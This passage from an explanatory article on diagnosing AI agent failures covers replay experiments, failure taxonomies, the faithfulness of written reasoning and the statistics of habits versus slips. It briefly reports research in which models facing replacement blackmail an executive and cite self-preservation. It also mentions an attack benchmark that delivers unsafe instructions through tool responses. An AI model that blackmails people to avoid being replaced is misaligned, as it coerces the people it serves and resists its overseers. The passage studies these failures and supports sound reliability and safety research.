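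Their remedy is to treat a step as more suspect when the later steps that depend on it look bad. They measure that dependence by how much the model draws on the earlier step when it reads the later one. This raised accuracy from 39% to 48% on the short transcripts. On the long ones, where contamination should be worst, accuracy rose only from 33% to 34%, so something else must account for most of the errors there.

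The lost database case would produce the same kind of log. It would show missing tables, failed queries and a restore command that stops with an error, all after the transfer, but it would have no entry for the skipped check. A reader who picks the most alarming entry will blame the restore, although the live data was already gone and the backup already unusable by then.

Most failed transcripts also contain more than one error. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* applied the MAST catalogue to 310 transcripts of agents handling faults in IT systems. Even Gemini-3-Flash, whose failures it describes as clean, averaged 2.6 types of failure per transcript. Identifying which error caused the failure takes a causal judgement, and *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that model judges can reach different diagnoses from identical inputs.

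### Faults that also appear in successful runs

MAST is one of several failure taxonomies, which sort faults into types so that engineers can count them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes its current version as containing 1,642 transcripts from seven agent frameworks, with the failure types grouped under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the finished task. These counts show which faults are common, but an investigator also needs successful runs to learn which ones matter.

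The migration example shows why. By the earlier calculation, the agent skipped the check in about 92% of its failed migrations and 76% of its successful ones. If skipping made no difference, the figure for failed migrations would still be 80%, so a team that collects only failures could easily read too much into the 92%. The evidence that skipping matters is the difference between 92% and 76%, which the team can't calculate without data on successful migrations.

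*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) made this comparison for "incorrect verification", the MAST label for an agent that approves a faulty output. This label had a larger gap between failed and successful runs than any other, but its size depended on the model.

| Model | Failed runs with the fault | Successful runs with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
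| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

GPT-OSS-120B approves a faulty output in nearly every failed run and in half of the successful ones, so finding this fault in a failed transcript is weak evidence of why that run failed. Some of the gap between failed and successful runs also comes from how the fault is defined, because an agent can only approve a faulty output if there is one, and faulty outputs are more common in runs that fail.

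The choice of test cases can also make a count misleading. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* examines ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs in which attackers try to make agents do something unsafe. Of the test cases that the researchers could classify, 84.6% delivered the attack through the response of an outside service. The share among classified successful attacks was almost the same, at 84.9%, so it does not by itself show that agents are too trusting of such responses. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, the researchers could not tell whether this route of attack made any difference.

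### Whether the written reasoning is the real reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not show the actual basis for the decision. Suppose the migration agent wrote, "The nightly backup job reported success, so no further check is needed." It may have skipped the check because it trusted the report, or it may have been going to skip the check anyway and produced a plausible justification.

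In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether it appeared in the reasoning. It did 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1.

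A model can follow a hint like that without working anything out, which may be why models so often don't mention it. Later in 2025, the evaluation organisation METR repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps to use, and the models almost always wrote those steps out. Written reasoning is therefore a better guide to long calculations than to small influences. Leaving out a backup check takes no calculation, so the migration agent's explanation for it is less reliable than a written calculation would be.

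Models also react to things they have no evident reason to mention. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. Models corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they were presented this way. An agent may therefore let an error stand because the error appears in its own earlier reasoning, and a reader won't find that reason in the transcript.

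Resampling gives a more direct measure of how much a written reason matters. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Thought Anchors*. They cut off a model's reasoning just before a chosen sentence, had the model continue from there 100 times, and compared the final answers with those it gave when the sentence was kept. They excluded continuations that began by making the same point as the removed sentence. On mathematics problems, sentences that set out a plan or questioned an earlier step tended to change the answer more than sentences that carried out a calculation.

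In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first gets 20, because each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first of those 20 digits is a zero. The turning point is an unremarkable sentence in which the model proposes also converting the number to decimal.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies resampling to agents. In a simulated company, some models that learn they will be replaced blackmail an executive, and their reasoning mentions self-preservation. Resampling those sentences changed the rate of blackmail little, which suggests that the stated motive had little effect on the decision. The researchers also found that a model often restates a deleted plan a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed out. Hints that a model never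 mentioned shifted its reasoning gradually over many sentences, and the shift persisted after the researchers removed the hint.

An engineer could test the migration agent's sentence about the nightly job in the same way. If the agent still skips the check in about 80 of 100 continuations without that sentence, its usual rate, the stated reason made little difference. If it skips the check in only 10, the sentence probably influenced the decision. The engineer needs access to the model and its full reasoning, but some developers release only a summary of it.

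### What the investigator can take from the log

A transcript is good evidence of what information the agent had. An investigator with a complete log can tell whether the administrator's note was there, whether a disk warning arrived before the transfer, and whether the entry the agent relied on concerned the right database. Zheng and colleagues cite TraceElephant, a benchmark that records the full input to every step, as evidence that complete records make the decisive step substantially easier to find.

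A complete log can also show that the agent failed to do something, if the investigator checks it for each option the agent had. The order of events rules out some possible causes, since nothing the agent did after the data was lost can have caused the loss. An entry between the decision and the loss, such as a report on the state of the backup, can narrow the range of estimates for the probability that the decision was responsible, as a later section explains.

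A transcript is more useful for suggesting the cause of a failure than for establishing it. On 85 TraceElephant transcripts, Jin and colleagues' classifier ranked the step labelled as the cause first only 36% of the time, but placed it in its top five 78% of the time. Half of those transcripts have 13 turns or fewer, so five guesses would often include the right step by chance. In a longer run, though, a shortlist of five saves a lot of work. In and colleagues found that pooling the verdicts of models from different developers gave a better ranking than asking one model repeatedly.

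A hypothesis is ready to test when it specifies what to change and at what point in the run. For the lost database, an engineer could restart the agent just before the transfer and force the check, or restart it with the misleading log entry removed and see whether it still skips the check.

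## Re-running the agent from the point of decision

A replay restores an earlier state of an episode and runs the agent onward from it. Chance affects both the agent and its environment, so a single replay is weak evidence of what caused the failure. An engineer who suspects that the skipped backup check was the cause therefore forces the check in many replays and counts the losses.

She also needs a second set of replays in which the agent skips the check again. At the rates in the migration example, about 10 of 100 replays with the check would end in a loss, compared with about 30 of 100 without it, so the check lowers the loss rate by about 20 percentage points. If she compared the replays with the check only to the original run, which ended in a loss, she would credit the check with preventing about 90 losses, even though about 70 of 100 runs would have avoided a loss without it.

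Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often agents recover without help. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer and collected 62 failed runs on tasks that the agents failed repeatedly. When they restarted these runs at a random step and repeated the agent's original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. They therefore scored every proposed correction against a paired placebo, a set of replays that repeat the original action at the same step. Corrections from the best of thirteen language models raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo.

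Restarting the whole task is a poor substitute for a replay, because the agent may never reach the same decision. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 536 failures of multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. Restarting reproduced the original failure 68% of the time, compared with 81% for a replay from the point of failure. The gap grew to 26 percentage points when the replay kept at least nine recorded steps. The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each from the beginning, and 39 of them failed at least once.

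An engineer can restore the earlier state by loading a snapshot, which is a saved copy of the files, databases and running programs. If she has no snapshot, she can start the agent from the beginning and feed it the recorded responses. Luan and colleagues' software intercepts each request to a model or tool and returns the logged response if the request matches the one in the log. If a request doesn't match, the software stops early. Otherwise, it switches to live responses at the chosen step.

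Both methods have limits. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank replay above other evidence about which steps mattered, but warn that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing outside services limit it. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia had received too many requests and refused one that it had answered in the original run. An engineer should also replay a migration on an isolated copy, because replaying it on the live system could lose data a second time.

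### Five interventions

Shah's Causal Agent Replay offers five changes an engineer can make at a chosen step. After each change, the agent decides every later step again.

| Intervention | Example in the migration | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the action | Let the agent choose again on identical input | How much depended on that one draw |
| Force an action | Make the agent run the check | The action |
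| Replace an observation | Return a different result from the log search | The decision basis |
| Edit the history | Delete the misleading entry from what the agent has read | The decision basis |
| Swap the model | Let another model take over | The policy from that step onward |

Forcing the action tests whether the choice affected the result. It gives the 30% and the 10%, but doesn't show why the agent skipped the check.

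Redrawing the action is a weaker test when the agent usually repeats the error. The migration agent skips the check again in 80% of redraws, so the loss rate after a redraw is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%, only four points below the 30% rate when it skips the check. If the agent skipped the check only once in fifty runs, a redraw would nearly always correct the error and the loss rate would fall to about 10%. A small effect from redrawing can therefore mean either that the step hardly mattered or that it mattered a lot but the agent keeps making the same choice.

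To test the decision basis, the engineer changes what the agent knows and lets it choose. She may not need to run the rest of the task. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep the run fixed up to one decision, edit only the text the model sees there, and compare samples of its next action with and without the edit. This takes little compute and avoids differences that arise later in the run for unrelated reasons. On its own, though, it only shows that the information changed the action.

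Together, the two tests cover the whole path from flawed reasoning to failure. Suppose deleting the misleading log entry reduces how often the agent skips the check from 80% to 20%. The expected loss rate then falls from 26% to 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%. The entry therefore raised the risk of loss by 12 points, which is the 60-point change in how often the agent skips the check multiplied by the 20-point effect of skipping it.

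Editing the history can introduce new problems. Deleting a long entry also shortens the text, and length alone may affect a model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, suggest a control that replaces the entry with harmless text of the same length. They also point out that an error may already have changed the agent's environment. If an agent has deleted a table and the engineer corrects only the history, the agent will read that the table is safe while working on a database that lacks it. The agent would never meet that situation in practice, so its behaviour there reveals little about the original failure.

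An engineer can also force the agent to gather information and then let it decide. Some of Canale and Soulis's tasks put essential facts in images, such as a handwritten delivery date. In 17 of the 33 failures at this level, the agent had never opened an image. Correcting those runs raised success by an average of 50 points, compared with 28 points for failures where the agent had looked at the images. If forcing the agent to look is enough to rescue a run, the agent probably failed because it was missing a fact, not because it misused the facts it had.

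Swapping the model is the least precise of the five. If another model usually saves the data from the same starting point, a better policy was available. But the new model also makes every later decision, so the comparison can't show which decision made the difference.

None of the five alters the environment, although an agent's earlier work can leave it in a bad state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correctly repaired copy, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work.

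### Why harmless early steps seem influential

Redrawing one step also redraws every step after it. An early step that had nothing to do with the failure can therefore appear important, because redrawing it gives the agent another chance at the later decision that did matter.

A three-step version of the migration shows the problem. The agent reads the request, skips the check and starts the transfer. It always reads the request the same way, and always starts the transfer once it has skipped the check. Suppose first that the environment involves no chance, so the company always loses data after a skipped check and never after a completed one.

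If the engineer redraws the first step, the agent reaches the check again and skips it 80% of the time, so the loss rate is 80%. Redrawing the second step also gives 80%. Redrawing the third gives 100%, because by then it is too late to check. Since the original run ended in a loss, the first two steps each appear to have an effect of 20 points, even though the first step, reading the request, did no harm.

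Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule. It places the cause at the latest step where redrawing still has an effect, meaning the confidence interval around the effect excludes zero. Here the rule correctly identifies the second step. It also identified the correct step when Shah tested it on a similar three-step model whose middle step decided the result.

The rule works less well when the environment is random again. The middle column below shows the results of redrawing the steps at the usual rates of 30% and 10%.

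| Step | Loss rate if the agent redraws this step | Loss rate if it repeats this step and redraws the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | 26% | 26% |
| Skip the check | 26% | 30% |
| Start the transfer | 30% | 30% |

All of these rates are far below the 100% of the observed run. The third step now appears to have an effect of 70 points, and because it is the latest step, the rule identifies the transfer command as the cause. The improvement actually occurs because each replay also draws new random outcomes from the environment. Shah's demonstrations avoid this problem because they use simulated tools that return the same results every time.

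A paired placebo like Canale and Soulis's corrects the error. The right-hand column shows the loss rate when the agent repeats its original action at the step and chooses its later actions afresh. The columns differ only at the second step, and by just four points, because redrawing the skip usually produces another skip. The engineer would need thousands of replays to detect that gap reliably. Forcing the check produces a gap of 20 points, which is much easier to detect.

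Even when the rule works as intended, it finds the last chance to avoid the failure, which may come long after the first mistake. Suppose the migration software requires confirmation before it overwrites anything, and the agent sometimes backs out then. The confirmation would be the point of commitment, although the agent's first mistake was skipping the check. The last chance may be more useful to an engineer who wants to add a safeguard, but correcting the agent's reasoning requires finding the earlier step.

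### Failures that need two errors

Some failures happen only when an agent makes two separate mistakes. Suppose an agent saves a faulty copy of a file and then deletes the original. Either mistake alone would be harmless. If the agent makes each mistake 30% of the time, independently, it loses the file in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of runs.

Testing one step at a time gives misleading answers for a run in which both mistakes occurred. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the chance of losing the file falls from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the second step lowers that chance to 30%, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, but the whole run raised the probability of failure by only 0.91. The point-of-commitment rule would identify the deletion but not the faulty copy.

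Shah uses Shapley values to divide responsibility for the failure among the agent's steps. In economics, Shapley values divide a team's earnings among its members according to what each adds, averaged over every order in which they could have joined. Shah's calculation starts with every step left to chance, then fixes the steps one by one at what the agent actually did. Each step is credited with the resulting increase in the probability of failure.

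If the faulty copy comes first, fixing it raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.30, and fixing the deletion then raises it from 0.30 to 1. If the deletion comes first, the numbers are the other way round. Each step's average is therefore:

½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

The two shares are equal and add up to 0.91. A third step, such as writing a polite closing message, would receive zero if fixing it never changed the probability.

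Shah tested the method on a synthetic model with this structure and these probabilities. The method estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two faulty steps and about 0 for the third. The estimated total was 0.909, compared with an exact value of 0.91. An exact calculation for a real run would be expensive, since a 20-step run has more than a million combinations of fixed and redrawn steps. Shah's software instead estimates the shares from a random sample of orders and stops when it reaches a spending limit.

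These results show that the estimator calculates correctly when someone has built the causes into the model. Shah validated the method only on synthetic models, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown. Real runs also have a problem that the synthetic model lacks, because holding later actions fixed while redrawing earlier ones produces some combinations that make no sense. For instance, if the redrawn actions don't include creating the copy, a recorded command to rename it has nothing to act on.

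### Testing a diagnosis by repairing the run

Several methods start with a diagnosis, write a correction for the suspect step, and see whether the run then succeeds.

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, do this for every step of a failed run. A language model proposes three small corrections per step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. They repaired 555 of 1,299 failures in arithmetic, programming and web research. They executed the corrected programs, but for tasks that could not be executed, a model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded, which is closer to rereading the transcript than to replaying the run.

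In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide each log into separate attempts, because agents often abandon one plan and start another, and ask a model to pick a suspect step in each attempt. They then edit the plan or an instruction at that step and run the agents onward. This rescued 18% of failures on one set of general tasks, 28% on another and 49% on a set of mathematics problems. If the run still fails, the diagnosis may be wrong, or the agents may not have followed the new instruction. Ma and colleagues could confirm or reject only 30% to 60% of their diagnoses.

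*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a further stage that uses the result of the repair to help revise the diagnosis. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it inserts a repair message into the recorded conversation and runs the agent again. It also tests placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step. These controls are valuable, but they ran at a slightly higher temperature than the real repairs, so temperature could explain some of any difference in results.

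Such controls matter because a repaired run may have succeeded by luck. In the migration example, the data survive 70% of the time after a skipped check. If an engineer made three meaningless edits to a step and replayed each once, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. Under CausalFlow's criterion, a harmless step would then almost always count as responsible for the failure. The risk is smaller for CausalFlow's programming tasks, where the same program normally gives the same result.

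Luan and colleagues describe a rerun that succeeded without correcting the original fault. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents first failed because the web pages they retrieved did not contain the weather observations. On the rerun they still had no observations, but they gave an answer of 30% based on general historical patterns, which the benchmark scored as correct.

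Luan and colleagues used rules and a language model to find suspicious steps, and repaired 20.2% of the failures with one replay each. Intervening at a random step repaired 3.7%, and three new attempts from the start repaired 6.9%. The targeted runs also received advice tailored to the suspected fault, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right step and how much came from the advice.

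A repair can also succeed by giving the agent information that it could not have had. CausalFlow's prompt for generating corrections includes the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 points on one set of web research tasks and by 6 on another. Similarly, telling the migration agent that its backup is corrupt would save the data, but that would not be evidence that the agent had reasoned badly without knowing it. Canale and Soulis limit this problem by allowing only one replacement action and discarding its free-text explanations, so the model that writes the correction can't pass advice to the agent.

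Even if a repair works every time and uses only information the agent had, it shows only that the new action was sufficient to avoid the failure, not that the original action caused it. Suppose the migration agent runs the check, finds nothing wrong and loses the data anyway, as happens in 10% of such runs. Inserting a command to make a second copy on another server might save the data every time. A repair-based method would then blame the step where the engineer inserted the command, although the agent had decided sensibly and was unlucky.

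Most failures also have more than one possible repair. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment would fix the run. In one of their real cases, an agent paid a customer's compensation but sent an inadequate email. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in at least four of five replays. Two others made the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and it succeeded in three of five. Both changes helped, so a successful replay doesn't show that the failure originated at the changed step.

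Canale and Soulis accept this limit and describe their score as a measure of effective intervention, not of root causes. That may be enough for an operator who needs a working system. An investigator who wants to determine fault has to replace the original action only with one that a competent agent would have taken with the same information, and compare the result with a replay of the original action. Forcing the backup check meets both conditions.

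### Whether the replay matches the original run

All these comparisons assume that the restored state matches the original, but a restored copy can look identical when it isn't. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one five times, and used a fixed script in place of a language model, so any difference had to come from the restoration.

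The five copies agreed in all 24 states. But they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The environment used numbers from a random stream, a long sequence fixed by a starting value called a seed, to determine which tool calls would fail. The snapshots contained the files and data but not the current position in that stream. The copies agreed because they all restarted from the same wrong position. Once the researchers saved and restored the position as well, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states at both failure rates.

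An engineer therefore has to compare restored copies with the original run, not just with each other. A state rebuilt by replaying the recorded steps from the same seed can be used instead of the original run, since it also matched in all 24 cases. The same mistake can spoil a comparison of failure rates. If 100 replays of the migration all start from the same position in the random stream, they may all have the same luck and provide little more evidence than one.

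It is still unclear how much these mismatches matter in practice. In the experiment, the script retried failed calls until they worked, and the final grade was the same in every case. Nobody has measured how much the mismatches would affect an agent run by a language model, which might react to a failed call by changing its plan.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should publish a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run. A claim about what would have happened in one particular run needs exact replay, in which the restored run follows the original step by step when given the same random numbers. A claim about failure rates needs only statistical agreement, in which restored and original conditions produce results within a margin the researchers set in advance. They found no such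 measurement in the earlier replay methods they examined, including DoVer, REFLECT, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay.

Canale and Soulis come close in their own environment, which contains no randomness. Before each intervention, they repeat every recorded action and confirm that every response is identical. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies which reconstructed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, are fit for analysis. It cautions that matching observations do not show that a repair would be useful.

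Exact replay is hardest when the agent runs on a hosted model, which a company serves over the internet to many customers at once. The rounding and batching effects described earlier can change a model's output even at temperature zero, and Shah notes that some leading models do not let users set the temperature at all. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated a few requests to a hosted model with the same wording and seed, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 responses matched. The hosted sample is tiny, and the service may have ignored the seed, but an engineer in the same position would be unable to replay the run exactly either way.

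The engineer can still estimate failure rates by running the hosted model many times, provided the model hasn't changed. Companies update their models, so a replay weeks after an incident may test a different model from the one that failed. Forcing the check at a given moment avoids part of this problem because she makes that choice herself, but the model still makes every later decision.

### What the failure rates leave open

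A faithful set of replays shows how often the company loses data from this state with and without the check. If it loses data in 30% of replays when the agent skips the check and 10% when the agent runs it, the engineer has good reason to require the check.

She still doesn't know whether the company would have lost its data in the original run even with the check. Each replay starts from the same state, but disk faults and network delays then occur at random, so the 100 runs with the check are 100 new migrations. None of them is paired with a run without the check that had the same faults and delays. As with Ann and the medicine, the two rates are compatible with more than one answer.

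The more of the relevant luck came before the snapshot, the less remains unknown. If the backup was already corrupt at that point and nothing else mattered, every replay without the check would lose the data and every replay with it would succeed. The engineer could then be nearly certain that the check would have saved this database. With rates of 30% and 10%, some of the luck that decides the result comes after the snapshot and can vary from one replay to the next.

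## Telling a habit from a slip with few runs

Re-running an agent from the point of decision also shows how often it makes the same choice. The migration agent has a habit of skipping the backup check, which it does in 80% of its runs. An agent that skips the check once in fifty runs has made a slip. After a data loss, the transcripts of the two failures may look identical. The agent is at fault in both cases, but the remedies differ, and an engineer with only a few runs can easily confuse a habit with a slip.

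### Remedies for habits and slips

Repetition helps with slips. Suppose the engineer has the agent make the choice three times, independently, and follows the majority. An agent that skips the check 2% of the time will then skip it in

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

of migrations. For the agent that skips it 80% of the time, the same calculation gives about 90%. Voting almost eliminates the slip but makes the habit worse.

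Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a similar difference in test answers. They drew 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to each of a set of difficult science questions and averaged them in groups. Doubling the group size roughly halved the inconsistent part of the error and left the consistent part unchanged. They note that averaging is often impractical for agents, whose actions can be irreversible. The migration agent can vote on whether to run the check, but it can't start the transfer three times and keep the best result.

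Voting also works less well if the votes aren't independent. Three votes based on the same misleading log entry can all be wrong. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) similarly warns about raising an agent's success rate to the power of k to predict k successes in a row, because real runs often aren't independent.

Another remedy for slips is a well-timed reminder. *FIRE* (2026) studies agents that work by typing commands, on 87 tasks. Each model succeeded in exactly one of two identical attempts on 16 to 19 of the tasks. The researchers added short instructions that appear when a run reaches a state that preceded earlier failures. On the 14 tasks where these instructions applied to Terra, a mid-tier model, it performed about as well as the more expensive Sol did without them, at about half the cost.

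A habit will recur until someone changes the agent, its instructions or its tools, and a reminder may not be enough. The agent in *DeepEdu-F* (2026) added lessons to a written playbook as it worked through 500 tasks. It still failed 142 of them, and 81% of those failures resembled at least one later failure. *DeepEdu-F* measured resemblance with a text-similarity score, so some of the pairs may share a topic but not a mistake. For the migration, a more dependable fix is software that blocks the transfer until the check has run. This would prevent the error whether it came from a habit or a slip, but it would not improve the agent's reasoning.

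### How many re-runs are enough

Suppose the engineer restarts the agent 50 times from just before the decision, and it skips the check in 40 of those runs. The observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For small numbers of runs, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

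[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of runs, p is the observed proportion and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The engineer also has to decide what "usually" and "rarely" mean. If a habit is an error the agent makes more than half the time, and a slip is one it makes less than a fifth of the time, the results look like this:

| Re-runs that skip the check | 95% interval for the true rate | Verdict |
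|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% | Habit |
| 2 of 50 | 1% to 13% | Slip |
| 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% | Habit |

A strong habit can show up quickly, since five skips in a row rule out a skip rate of one half. Establishing a slip takes longer, because even if the agent runs the check every time, the engineer needs 16 runs before the interval for the skip rate falls entirely below 20%.

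"Inconclusive" is a useful verdict, and *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes it as a third possible result for tests of AI agents, alongside pass and fail. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its test runs. The test is inconclusive after 50 runs and after 100, and the agent passes only after 200.

The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable with so few runs. For 4 skips out of 5 it gives a range of 45% to 115%, and for 5 out of 5 it gives exactly 100%, with no margin of error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that such intervals are usually too narrow for small tests. In the simulations of *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% Wilson intervals from 15 pass-or-fail results contained the true rate 96% of the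 time, compared with 72% and 69% for two common alternatives, the t interval and the bootstrap. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommended the Wilson interval and one other method for small samples.

The count should leave out the original episode, which the engineer chose because it failed. She should also fix the number of re-runs in advance. If she keeps re-running the episode until the result looks convincing, the 95% interval will miss the true rate more than 5% of the time.

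### Variation that isn't a slip

An agent's choices can vary because its instructions are unclear. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on tasks in desktop software. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% every time. The researchers then added missing requirements to the instructions, taking them from the scripts that graded the tasks. With three attempts per task, the share that the agent solved every time rose from 45% to 58%. Some of the earlier failures therefore came from reasonable readings of a vague request. If the migration instructions say only "move the database safely", an agent that sometimes skips the check may be interpreting "safely" in different ways. Clearer instructions might then help more than voting would.

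Turning off the randomness in a model's choices doesn't reliably remove slips either. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried this with three smaller models, setting the temperature to zero and preventing the differences caused by processing requests in batches. Two models became more reliable and one became less reliable. The migration example suggests a possible reason. If the choice depended on a single draw, an agent that always took its most likely option would stop making the 2% slip, but it would follow the 80% habit every time.

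### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Statisticians describe the difference between consistent and inconsistent errors in terms of bias and variance. Bias is the distance between an agent's average choice and the right one, and variance measures how much its choices scatter around that average. The expected squared error is the sum of two parts:

error = bias² + variance

In the migration example, let 1 stand for running the check, the right choice, and 0 for skipping it. If an agent skips the check with probability q, its average choice is 1 − q, so its bias² is q² and its variance is q(1 − q). These add up to q, its error rate.

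| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit (skips 80%) | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Slip (skips 2%) | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 0.02 | 98% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. To score a set of questions, they divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Scores range from 0, where every error is consistent, to 1, where none is. Their main results use a logarithmic measure of error, but they report similar patterns with squared error.

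They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, generally with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On every task, errors varied more when the models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. The half with longer reasoning had more variable errors than the half with shorter reasoning, though the two were about equally accurate.

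On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a mathematical optimiser, and variable error made up a larger share of the total error in the larger of these models. They concluded that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate inconsistent errors and that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

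*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, objects that most of the experiments show consistency holding steady or improving with size, and that error-incoherence is a proportion, so a model with almost no errors can still score close to 1. A member of the research team agreed that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The team later revised its blog post. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, apologised for the hasty original but defended the paper, arguing that two of its three comparisons of more and less capable systems show a clear increase in inconsistency. Those two are a survey of people's opinions and the optimiser experiment, so they are weak evidence about language models on real tasks.

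He called the link between task length and inconsistent errors "extremely robust", but its cause is less certain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answer options look plausible than a short one, in which case the pattern would come from the questions rather than the models.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the data and shows that a model which gives the right answer eight times out of nine gets the maximum error-incoherence score of 1, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores only 0.125. These scores are reasonable for diagnosing a failure, because the first model's errors are slips and the second model's are mostly a habit. They are misleading only as a measure of a model's overall consistency.

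The same property affects comparisons between models. Suppose a small model makes 20 habitual errors and 10 slips on a test, and a larger one makes two habitual errors and five slips. Slips make up a third of the small model's errors and about 70% of the larger model's, although the larger model makes half as many slips. Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, including how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three model families. So larger models make fewer slips on these questions, even where slips account for a larger share of their errors.

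They also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, on 175 short questions designed to be unambiguous, with clear or important answers. Each model answered every question 20 times. The 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave fully compatible answers on 71% to 94% of the questions. These results are encouraging, but the test didn't involve tools or long tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found the most variable errors.

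Tests of agents have been less encouraging. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released over two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 191 tasks. They found that overall reliability, which combines consistency with measures such as how well an agent copes with reworded instructions, had improved only slightly. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. For each task, they calculate the consistency of the outcome as

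(2 × success rate − 1)²

and then average over tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails, so the score needs to be read alongside the success rate. It is also a rough measure of any single task. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs can never split evenly and often split quite unevenly.

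### When only the results are visible

Sometimes an investigator can't re-run the agent and knows only whether each migration kept its data, for example because an outside company operates the agent and shares nothing else. Suppose she knows that the agent either always skips the check, with a 30% chance of data loss, or always runs it, with a 10% chance.

A loss is three times as likely if the agent always skips the check, so each loss multiplies the odds that it does by 0.30/0.10 = 3. Each success multiplies them by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. If she starts with even odds, one loss raises the probability that the agent always skips the check to 75%, and a success after that lowers it to 70%. It takes between four and five successes to cancel out one loss.

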